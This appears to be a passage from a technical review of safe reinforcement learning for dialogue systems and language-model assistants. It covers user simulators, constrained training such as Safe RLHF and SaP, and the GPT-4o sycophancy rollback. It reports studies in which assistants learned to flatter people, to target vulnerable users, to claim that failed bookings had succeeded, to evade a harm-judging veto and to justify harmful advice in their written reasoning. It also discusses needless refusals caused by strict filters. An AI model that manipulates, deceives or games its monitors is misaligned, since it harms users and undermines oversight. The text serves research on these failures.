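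None of these tasks was a dialogue. In dialogue, exactly the same state hardly ever recurs, so simply counting visits to each state fails. Laroche and colleagues dealt with the same problem in a helicopter simulation by counting similar states as fractions of a visit. An ordinary deep Q-network trained on the recordings did worse than the baseline on average. Laroche and colleagues' version did better than the baseline on average, and with a high enough threshold it also improved the worst 10% of runs.

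Two follow-up papers relax the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on how far the new policy may depart from the baseline, which tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) handles recorded data from an unknown baseline policy, and gives dialogue systems as an example. It estimates the baseline from the data, keeps a guarantee relative to the true baseline and reports little loss of performance. This would suit a call centre where the baseline policy is the behaviour of its human staff.

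### An improvement that harms the newcomer

The requirement compares two averages. In the earlier example, switching everyone from speech to the keypad passes the test with any margin because overall success rises, even though impatient callers do much worse.

More data would not trigger the safeguard, because the method counts how often an action was taken in a state across all callers. Two thousand keypad calls put the action far above any reasonable threshold, although only 100 of them came from impatient people. The "worst 1%" in the experiments does not address this problem either, because it refers to unlucky data sets, not badly served users. When the method does fall back on the baseline, it copies the baseline's faults, so a company that already sends everyone to the keypad would keep losing half its impatient callers.

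Developers could require the new policy to be no worse for any known group, but the comparison would be far less precise for a group with 100 calls than for one with 1,900.

### Learning from logs without straying from them

Other methods for *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains on recordings alone, replace the count with a softer pull towards logged behaviour. A common form subtracts a penalty from the return:

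$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[G - \tau \sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Bigr].$$

If the recorded speakers gave a certain reply 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the penalty is $\tau \ln 100$, or 4.6$\tau$. The reply must bring at least that much extra reward before the policy always gives it. The penalty matters more for free text than for slot filling, because almost every possible sentence is missing from the logs, so its estimated value is a guess.

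Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, were early to try offline learning on open conversation, with 20,000 possible actions at each step. Their system learned from a fixed batch of conversations with people, without exploring. They used dropout to estimate the uncertainty of each Q-value and trained on a lower bound, so that poorly supported estimates counted for less. They could also extract several different reward functions from the same conversations afterward. When deployed online to talk with people, the trained systems did significantly better than earlier offline methods. *CHAI* (2022) applied offline reinforcement learning to task-oriented dialogue.

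More recent work doubts that fixed logs are enough. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a bound on how much the return can change when a policy departs from the one behind the logs. If the two differ by $\varepsilon$ on every turn of an $H$-turn conversation and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, the bound is

$$R_{\max}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

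which is 15$\varepsilon R_{\max}$ for five turns, 55 for ten and 210 for twenty. Their illustration is a mathematics tutor that makes a small slip early on. The student gets confused, and the conversation enters territory that the expert-led recordings do not contain, so the tutor has never learned to recover. The bound is a ceiling, and the actual loss may be much smaller. In their experiments, however, policies that practised on their own conversations did consistently better than policies that trained on fixed ones. Practising safely requires someone to talk to, which brings in the simulator.

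### Programs that play the user

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces how user simulators developed. Simulators in the 1990s chose the user's next move using statistical patterns. Later, agenda-based simulators followed handwritten rules about what the user still wanted to say. Neural networks came next, and now most developers give a language model a goal ("return the lamp, exchange the desk") and instruct it to behave like a customer. A newer approach fine-tunes the model on the user's side of real conversations.

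A policy in training learns to exploit the simulator's errors. In Carrara and colleagues' printed call, the policy asked for the type of food six times, and it could keep asking because their simulated callers never hung up in response to a spoken question. Simulators built on language models typically agree too readily. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that prompted simulators accept wrong answers or give away the correct one too early. If an assistant proposes a bad edit to a document, for example, the simulator compliments it where a person would have asked for another try, and the assistant learns to seek compliments. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also prove that errors in the simulator accumulate over turns by the same formula as departures from the logs.

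In *Safe Evaluation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri and Trischler propose including uncertainty about the simulator's behaviour in the policy's reward. In preliminary work, they found that this made evaluation more accurate and exploration more efficient.

One simple way to apply the idea is to run each policy against several simulators and subtract the spread of the scores from their mean. If policy A scores 20, 20 and 2 with three simulators and policy B scores 14, 14 and 13, their means are almost equal, at 14.0 and 13.7. After subtracting one standard deviation, A scores 5.5 and B scores 13.2. But this penalises a policy only where the simulators disagree. If all three are too patient, they agree, and the calculation doesn't penalise the policy for their shared mistake.

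### How far simulated users are from people

Language-model simulators do share mistakes. In the comparison with 451 people described earlier, Zhou and colleagues kept the customer-service agent fixed and changed only the user. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulators also differed from people in style. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In a small trial on 50 tasks, adding such findings to one simulator's prompt made some features more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

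The benchmark's automatic measure of success is also unreliable. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes.

The most relevant evidence about users missing from the simulator comes from *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026). They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age and dialect or country, and gave each person four shopping tasks from a pool of 18, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. *Calibration error* is the average gap, in percentage points, between simulated and human success across these difficulty levels.

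| Participants | Success with the agent | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| The same, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and eleven points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. The over-55 figure comes from only 22 people.

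Some of the calibration error is probably an artefact of simulating each task only five times. A task on which the agent succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the 0% group. Some tasks in that group would therefore look easier if they were run again, whether with real or simulated users. This can't explain the gap between dialects, since everyone drew on the same pool of tasks.

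Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulators. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the agent's errors and too little on misunderstandings. The same agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks also varied with the simulator, from 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulators.

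Simulators can also make a good policy fail a test by losing track of their assigned goals, such as which item the customer is supposed to return. Mehri and colleagues found that simulators failed to follow their goals 10–40% of the time. In about 50 conversations examined by hand, the most common failures were mixing up parts of the goal (33%), contradicting it (23%) and ending the conversation too early or not at all (21%). Training the simulator to track its own progress improved its success rate by up to 14.1 percentage points.

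### Do better simulators make better assistants?

User simulators that stay on task and also sound human are hard to build. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained a simulator with a reward for both. A second network, the discriminator, was used to distinguish the simulator's messages from those of real users. With a fixed discriminator, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to exploit the reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so the team retrained the discriminator every 25 steps.

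A test conversation counted as valid if, among other things, it covered at least 80% of the goal and fooled at least one of three detectors. With the new simulator, 46.2% of conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one. That is a large gain, but over half of the conversations still fail, and the test is lenient, since a conversation has to fool only one detector.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, asked 360 people to pick which of two messages a particular user had really written. People chose the simulator's message 57% of the time in chats and 50% of the time on Reddit threads, where 50% is what guessing would give. This is about as close as imitation of single messages can get. However, the simulator works from the user's earlier messages, and a new user has none. A convincing message also doesn't show that the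 simulator would lose patience at the same point as the real user.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants trained with such simulators serve people better, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model fine-tuned on the user's side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Then 283 people did writing tasks of at least five turns each, choosing between two assistants' replies at every turn. Language-model judges gave the scores out of 100 in the table.

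| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | People's preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no practice | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Practised with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Practised with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Practising with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it was tested against that simulator, but made no detectable difference with people (95% interval 46.5–54.9%). Practising with the fine-tuned simulator helped with people (54.3–61.8%), who also preferred the assistant trained this way to the one that had practised with role-play (57.3%). Giving the role-playing simulator varied personas only narrowed the gap on an automatic benchmark, and using a larger model for role-play brought no significant gain.

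Suh and colleagues suggest testing an assistant against simulators it did not train with, as a cheap substitute for a trial with people, but their own results give some reason for caution. The assistant that trained with role-play gained 12 points even against the fine-tuned simulator, yet people did not prefer it. Such a test may therefore rank assistants correctly without showing that any of them has improved. The human trial also covered only writing, where a mistake does not cause harm such as a lost booking, and its preference rate is again an average over participants.

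### Users in neither the logs nor the simulator

Test results can only limit how much a group missing from the test could change the average success rate. If a policy succeeds on 96% of test calls and 5% of future callers resemble nobody in the test, overall success will be between 91.2% and 96.2%, but success for the missing 5% could be anything from zero to 100%. This calculation also requires the size of the group, and an estimate from the logs will be too low if most of its members have already left.

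Testing with people reduces uncertainty slowly. If 300 different people each make one call and none hangs up, the overall hang-up rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but one caller in a hundred could still hang up every time. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then testing the agents with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds. They also want benchmarks to describe the participants, since their own were mostly English speakers in the United States.

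A company can completely check the properties that don't depend on the user. If the program blocks any payment without a confirmation, or a third repetition of the same question, it does so for every caller, including those nobody anticipated. These checks cover the system's actions but not the caller's reaction to them.

Designers who don't know how patient callers are can also vary the simulated hang-up probability from 0 to 100% and find the point where the new policy becomes worse than the old one. In the keypad example that point is 15%, because speech succeeds 85% of the time and the keypad works unless the caller hangs up. The company then knows before launch that the keypad is the wrong choice for any caller more than 15% likely to hang up. It does not know how many such people will call, so the first live calls still need a fallback.

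## Do the same problems and remedies apply to language-model assistants?

Assistants such as ChatGPT share the telephone systems' basic problem, but the remedies apply to them less well. Developers train one policy on a score averaged over many people, and the next user may have a weakness that few people in the data had. Because an assistant can write almost anything, its developers can't list the risky actions in advance, as they could with the keypad. Users may also welcome harmful answers. An impatient caller shows displeasure by hanging up, but someone who hopes to hear that one more bet is a good idea may give that answer a thumbs-up and come back the next day.

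This changes which users a system keeps. In the earlier example of callers who leave for good, the worst-served people disappear from the logs, but here they may stay the longest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of newcomers are easily flattered, and that 95% of them return each week, compared with 90% of everyone else. The earlier retention formula gives 2/0.05 = 40 of them for every 98/0.10 = 980 others. They make up 3.9% of users, almost twice their share of newcomers, so their ratings have more influence on the next round of training.

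### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an assistant learns from ratings that users give for bad reasons. The tests used four simulated settings with about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
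| Therapy talk | The user has a harmful habit, such as gambling, and wants approval | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

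In each round of training, the assistant talked to users simulated by a language model, which also rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from individual replies marked good or bad. They repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

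The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. It behaved well at the start, apart from some cases in action advice, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Every user in these first runs rewarded the bad behaviour, but that did not guarantee that the assistant would learn it. With KTO, new behaviour arises only through random variation in the assistant's replies. Safety training had made harmful replies rare, but this did little to stop the assistant from learning to produce them.

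### Two users in a hundred

Most people in a conversation like therapy would probably prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, who gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and others who did not. Background notes on each user described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Harming these vulnerable users earns more reward, so identifying them makes the harm possible. In the keypad problem, by contrast, identifying impatient callers would have let a policy trained on the same reward protect them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed because a model normally has no information about the individual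 who will rate it.

The word "gullible" in the notes was not essential. In further tests, half the users were gameable and the researchers changed the clues:

- When the only difference was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the assistant learned the harmful behaviour even faster.
- When there were no notes and the opening messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled to separate the groups in one turn but managed easily in two.
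- When both groups began with identical messages, it could learn who was gameable only from the conversation. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The last test is the closest to meeting a complete stranger, but its error rate depends on the even split between gameable and other users. Suppose that gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 4, and that other users do the opposite. Encouragement then earns more on average once the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 50%. If half of all users are gameable, the slightest hint that this user is one of them is enough to favor encouragement. If only 2% are, the evidence has to be more than 49 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from another user. Five independent hints, each 2.2 times as likely to come from a gameable user, would be enough because 2.2⁵ is about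 52. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could collect that many.

### How the safeguards fared

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the assistant's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard worked.

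The second was a veto by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried four versions: a simple question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

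In booking assistance, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant learned instead to cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. The judge could see the failed booking and had been told that hiding such an error was deception, but it still missed much of this behaviour. In therapy talk and political questions, the veto removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

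Standard tests were also poor at detecting the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on two benchmarks for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Its harmful behaviour appeared only with certain users, whom the benchmarks did not include.

Williams and colleagues also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before each reply. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Anyone monitoring it for bad intent would therefore have found mostly expressions of concern. Such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

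No real people took part in these experiments, and some conditions were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience at first. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but they can't show how often this happens in practice. A concurrent study by Wen and colleagues found a milder version of the effect with real people, in which models trained on human feedback became better at misleading their evaluators. Williams and colleagues also trained on conversations of up to ten steps, which might have given more room for manipulation, but training was unstable and harm did not increase noticeably.

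### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A related failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,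 says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update passed most of its tests:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that it felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None was part of the release process |

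OpenAI decided to launch because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

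The trial with users could not have caught this fault reliably, because it measured whether people liked the replies. A limit on hang-ups would have missed it for the same reason. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release covered questions about suicide and health, but they focused mostly on malicious users rather than on people who receive too much agreement. OpenAI's account doesn't compare types of user, so it provides no evidence of targeting like that in the therapy-talk experiment.

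The episode illustrates a weakness of weighted sums. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 3 on user ratings. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, flattery changes the total by −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so training discourages it. At a weight of 0.5, the change is +0.5, so training encourages it, even though the main signal is unchanged. A separate limit on sycophancy would stay the same when designers added another signal, but it would require a way to measure sycophancy.

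Some researchers now deliberately build knowledge of the user's personality into the policy. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a system to persuade simulated users to donate to a children's charity. At every turn, the system estimates 81 numbers that describe the user's personality, then chooses among 27 persuasive strategies. This raised the persuasion reward.

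Their reward gives a weight of 0.4 to agreement, 0.4 to the donation and 0.2 to a penalty if the user has a change of mind. The penalty made reversals rarer, but it can be outweighed by the other two terms. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a user who agrees under pressure and then backs out without donating still adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the reward. A policy could therefore earn reward by pressing people who later regret agreeing. A limit on the rate of reversals would keep such cases below a stated level.

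### Separate models for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained approach to language models. Ordinary RLHF uses one reward model, so raters have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement. Dai and colleagues instead asked raters to compare two replies separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to commit a violent crime, for example, a detailed answer is rated more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. The raters also marked each reply safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

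The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $R$, and the harm judgements train a cost model $C$. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the cost model is fitted so that

$$P(y \text{ is unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}} .$$

A cost of 0 is the boundary between safe and unsafe. A cost of 2 means an 88% chance that raters would call the reply unsafe, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance.

Ideally, the cost of every reply would be at most 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because it would have to hold for every possible reply. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average:

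$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d ,$$

where $d$ is a safety margin chosen by the developers. Training adjusts λ by the Lagrangian method described earlier.

This limit is harder to interpret than a hang-up rate. Suppose that safe replies have a cost of −5 and harmful ones a cost of 10. With $d = 0$, up to a third of replies could be harmful without breaking the limit, because 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 5 = 0. With $d = 4$, the maximum falls to one in fifteen. If the model then made its safe replies safer, at −8 each, the maximum would rise to 22%. Extra caution on harmless prompts can thus offset harm elsewhere. Scoring each reply as 0 (safe) or 1 (harmful) would avoid this, but it would treat a mild insult and instructions for a serious crime as equally bad.

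Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small assistant trained on 52,000 examples of instructions. They ran the process three times, collecting new judgements and retraining both models in each round. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still made the assistant produce harmful replies. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The adaptive λ also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weight did.

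Later methods change parts of this design. *Primal-Dual DPO* aims to reduce the memory and computing needed to train three separate models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive λ with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the assistant's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the assistant generates text.

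### Learning where the safe region ends

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) presents a method that also leaves the weights unchanged. The method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), works on the numbers inside a network that represent the text so far. It uses examples labelled safe or unsafe to learn a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, that should contain the representations of safe text and exclude those of unsafe text. Each side, or facet, is one constraint.

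Let $h_0$ be the network's current internal state and $f(h)$ the features that SaP computes from a state $h$. Before the model produces the next token, SaP looks for the nearest state inside the safe region:

$$\min_h\ \lVert h-h_0\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_k^{\top} f(h) \le \xi_k \ \text{ for every facet } k .$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the direction of facet $k$, and $\xi_k$ is its threshold. If a state scores 1.3 on a facet with a threshold of 1.0, SaP shifts it just enough to bring the score down to 1.0. SaP doesn't change a state that is already inside the region. The constraint therefore applies to every token rather than to an average over prompts, although the program solves the problem only approximately.

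Chen and colleagues tested SaP on nine kinds of attack meant to make a model answer harmful requests. For each model, they trained SaP on examples of the three most effective kinds. The table also shows how accurately SaP and an ordinary neural network of the same size classified text as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With SaP | Accuracy of SaP | Accuracy of ordinary network |
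|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

The ordinary network classified text more accurately but gave a weaker defence when used to steer the model in the same way. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor predictor of how well a learned constraint will control a model.

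Some facets specialised in particular kinds of harm, such as bullying or kidnapping, although the training labels did not name any categories. This could help developers see why SaP intervened. The results provide little evidence about vulnerable users, however, because the user in every attack was the adversary. SaP would protect a gullible person from bad encouragement only if its training examples included such conversations labelled unsafe.

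### One reply or a whole conversation

Most of these methods evaluate replies one at a time, which can hide harm that builds up over a conversation. If 1% of replies are harmful and the risk is independent from turn to turn, a twenty-reply conversation has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Twenty mildly flattering replies may also do harm together even if none of them would alone.

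*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a formulation that could cover a whole conversation. Its state includes the dialogue history, and each kind of harm has a learned cost with a limit on its discounted total.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained an assistant to handle complaints about food deliveries, with a limit on the average cost per conversation. The cost was issuing a voucher as compensation, and the voucher rate had to stay below 30%. This limit protects the company's money rather than the customer, but the problem resembles flattery. Customers welcome vouchers, so a policy trained only on satisfaction gives away too many. The same method could limit a harm that users enjoy if a program could count it as easily as a voucher.

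The policy earns reward for the customer's final satisfaction and for following service guidelines, and loses λ whenever it issues a voucher. The basic update for λ tends to overshoot, so Gao and colleagues use a *PID controller*, a standard device from engineering. If $e_k$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit in round $k$, the new weight is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + K_P e_k + K_I \sum_{j\le k} e_j + K_D (e_k-e_{k-1}),$$

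kept between zero and a maximum. The first correction responds to the current excess, the second to the excess accumulated so far, and the third to whether it is growing or shrinking. With gains of 2, 0.5 and 1, a current excess of 0.05, an accumulated excess of 0.12 and a drop of 0.02 since the last round, λ rises by 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.14.

With no penalty, the smaller of the two models issued vouchers at a rate of 38.8%. A fixed penalty cut this to 24.6%, well below the limit, but produced the lowest customer satisfaction of the variants tested, at 2.52 out of 5. The rate was 34.5% with the basic adaptive update and 30.8% with the PID controller, which was slightly over the limit and had a satisfaction score of 2.74.

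The researchers sorted their simulated customers into five levels of cooperativeness and tested every model on a harder and an easier mix. The values are averages over three tests.

| Model | Satisfaction, harder mix | Vouchers, harder mix | Satisfaction, easier mix | Vouchers, easier mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| Small model, trained on recorded dialogues | 2.00 | 41.7% | 2.16 | 42.9% |
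| Small model, with the limit | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| Larger model, with the limit | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

The small model exceeded its limit by more with the easier customers, so a policy that nearly meets a limit with one population may miss it with another. The larger model stayed within the limit both times. The gains in satisfaction call for some caution because simulated customers also supplied the satisfaction reward in training. Practice with a simulator can raise an assistant's scores without making people prefer it, as the previous section described.

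The methods differ both in what they limit and in whether the limit is an average:

| Method | What the cost covers | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | One reply | Average over prompts and replies |
| *Primal-Dual DPO* | One reply | Average over prompts and replies |
| SaP | The text so far | Every token |
| *Learning Natural Language Constraints* | Total over the interaction | Separate limit for each kind of harm |
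| Gao and colleagues' method | Vouchers in a conversation | Average over conversations |

### Can the policy exploit the cost model?

A company can count hang-ups and vouchers exactly, but it has to use a learned model to estimate the harm in an assistant's reply, and that model makes mistakes. Training then searches for replies with high reward and low estimated harm, so it may find harmful replies that the model wrongly rates as safe.

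Suppose that 10% of an assistant's replies are harmful and the cost model misses one in ten of those, so only 1% of all replies are harmful and undetected. If users rate these undetected replies highly, training makes them more common. The cost model's 90% detection rate then no longer applies, because it described the old mix of replies. The booking assistant changed in much this way when it stopped making false claims and began talking customers out of their trips.

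Developers can update the cost model as the assistant changes, as Dai and colleagues did in each of their three rounds. This helps only partly, because the assistant can change again before the next update, and raters may also overlook subtle manipulation. Where possible, counting something the program can verify is safer. For example, a booking system can compare what the assistant told the customer with the result the booking tool returned, but there is no similar record of whether advice preyed on someone's loneliness.

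### Does an average limit protect an unusual person?

As with impatient callers, a limit on the average across all users can fail to protect a small group. If 2% of users are gameable, an assistant could give harmful encouragement to every one of them and still stay within a 3% limit.

The constraint can even direct harm towards these users. When harmful replies are limited, the policy gets the highest ratings by using them on the users whose ratings they raise most. In the earlier example, encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 5 points and lowers everyone else's by 5, so a constrained policy would give all its permitted harmful replies to gameable users. With a limit of 1%, it would still harm half of them.

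*Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* cites a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues that replaces the expected-cost limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. Their later method, described earlier, compares whole distributions of harm. Neither method protects each group of users separately. Setting a separate limit for each type of user, as suggested earlier, works only for the types that developers think to define. In the favourite-colour test, nobody would have thought to check the trait that marked out the victims.

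Testing by type of user can at least reveal the problem. Suppose a judge detects half of all harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, a model that harms only gameable users would have about 20 flagged replies, compared with 10 for a harmless model, a difference that is easy to overlook. In a sample of only gameable users, the numbers would be 500 and 10.

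Williams and colleagues also gave a trained model the same message from the same fictional person, changing only the character traits. The model gave sound advice to one version and harmful encouragement to the other. Such paired prompts take little effort to produce and require no information about how common each trait is. They can test only the traits someone thinks to vary, so they would help least with a user whose weakness nobody has anticipated.

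### Do strict limits cause needless refusals?

An assistant that refuses everything meets any limit on harmful replies. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is one reason for keeping a separate reward for helpfulness. Even so, strict limits can cause many needless refusals because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 95 of these and 2% of the rest. It then refuses 198 harmless requests, which make up about two thirds of all its refusals.

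In one extreme case, Chen and colleagues used the learned safe region to reject requests outright, without steering the model's internal state. Ministral-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. With steering, it scored 63.3%. The drop therefore came less from the safe region itself than from rejecting requests that fell outside it.

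Steering has its own drawback, since the steered Ministral model often produced incoherent text when attacked. Most exam questions are far from the boundary of what is safe, so a good MMLU score does not show that an assistant still answers sensitive but legitimate questions.

A filter that reacts to the topic can deny help to vulnerable users. In the therapy-talk experiment, a nurse worried about her lottery addiction uses many of the same words as someone looking for permission to gamble, so the filter would refuse both. If the cost model counts only harmful replies, refusing the nurse counts as a safe outcome.

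One remedy is to add a second limit, on refusals of requests that people have labelled harmless. The constrained formulation allows several limits, but they may conflict. If no available policy can keep harmful replies below 1% and needless refusals below 2%, the λ for each limit will keep rising without training reaching a solution, and the developers will have to decide which limit to relax.
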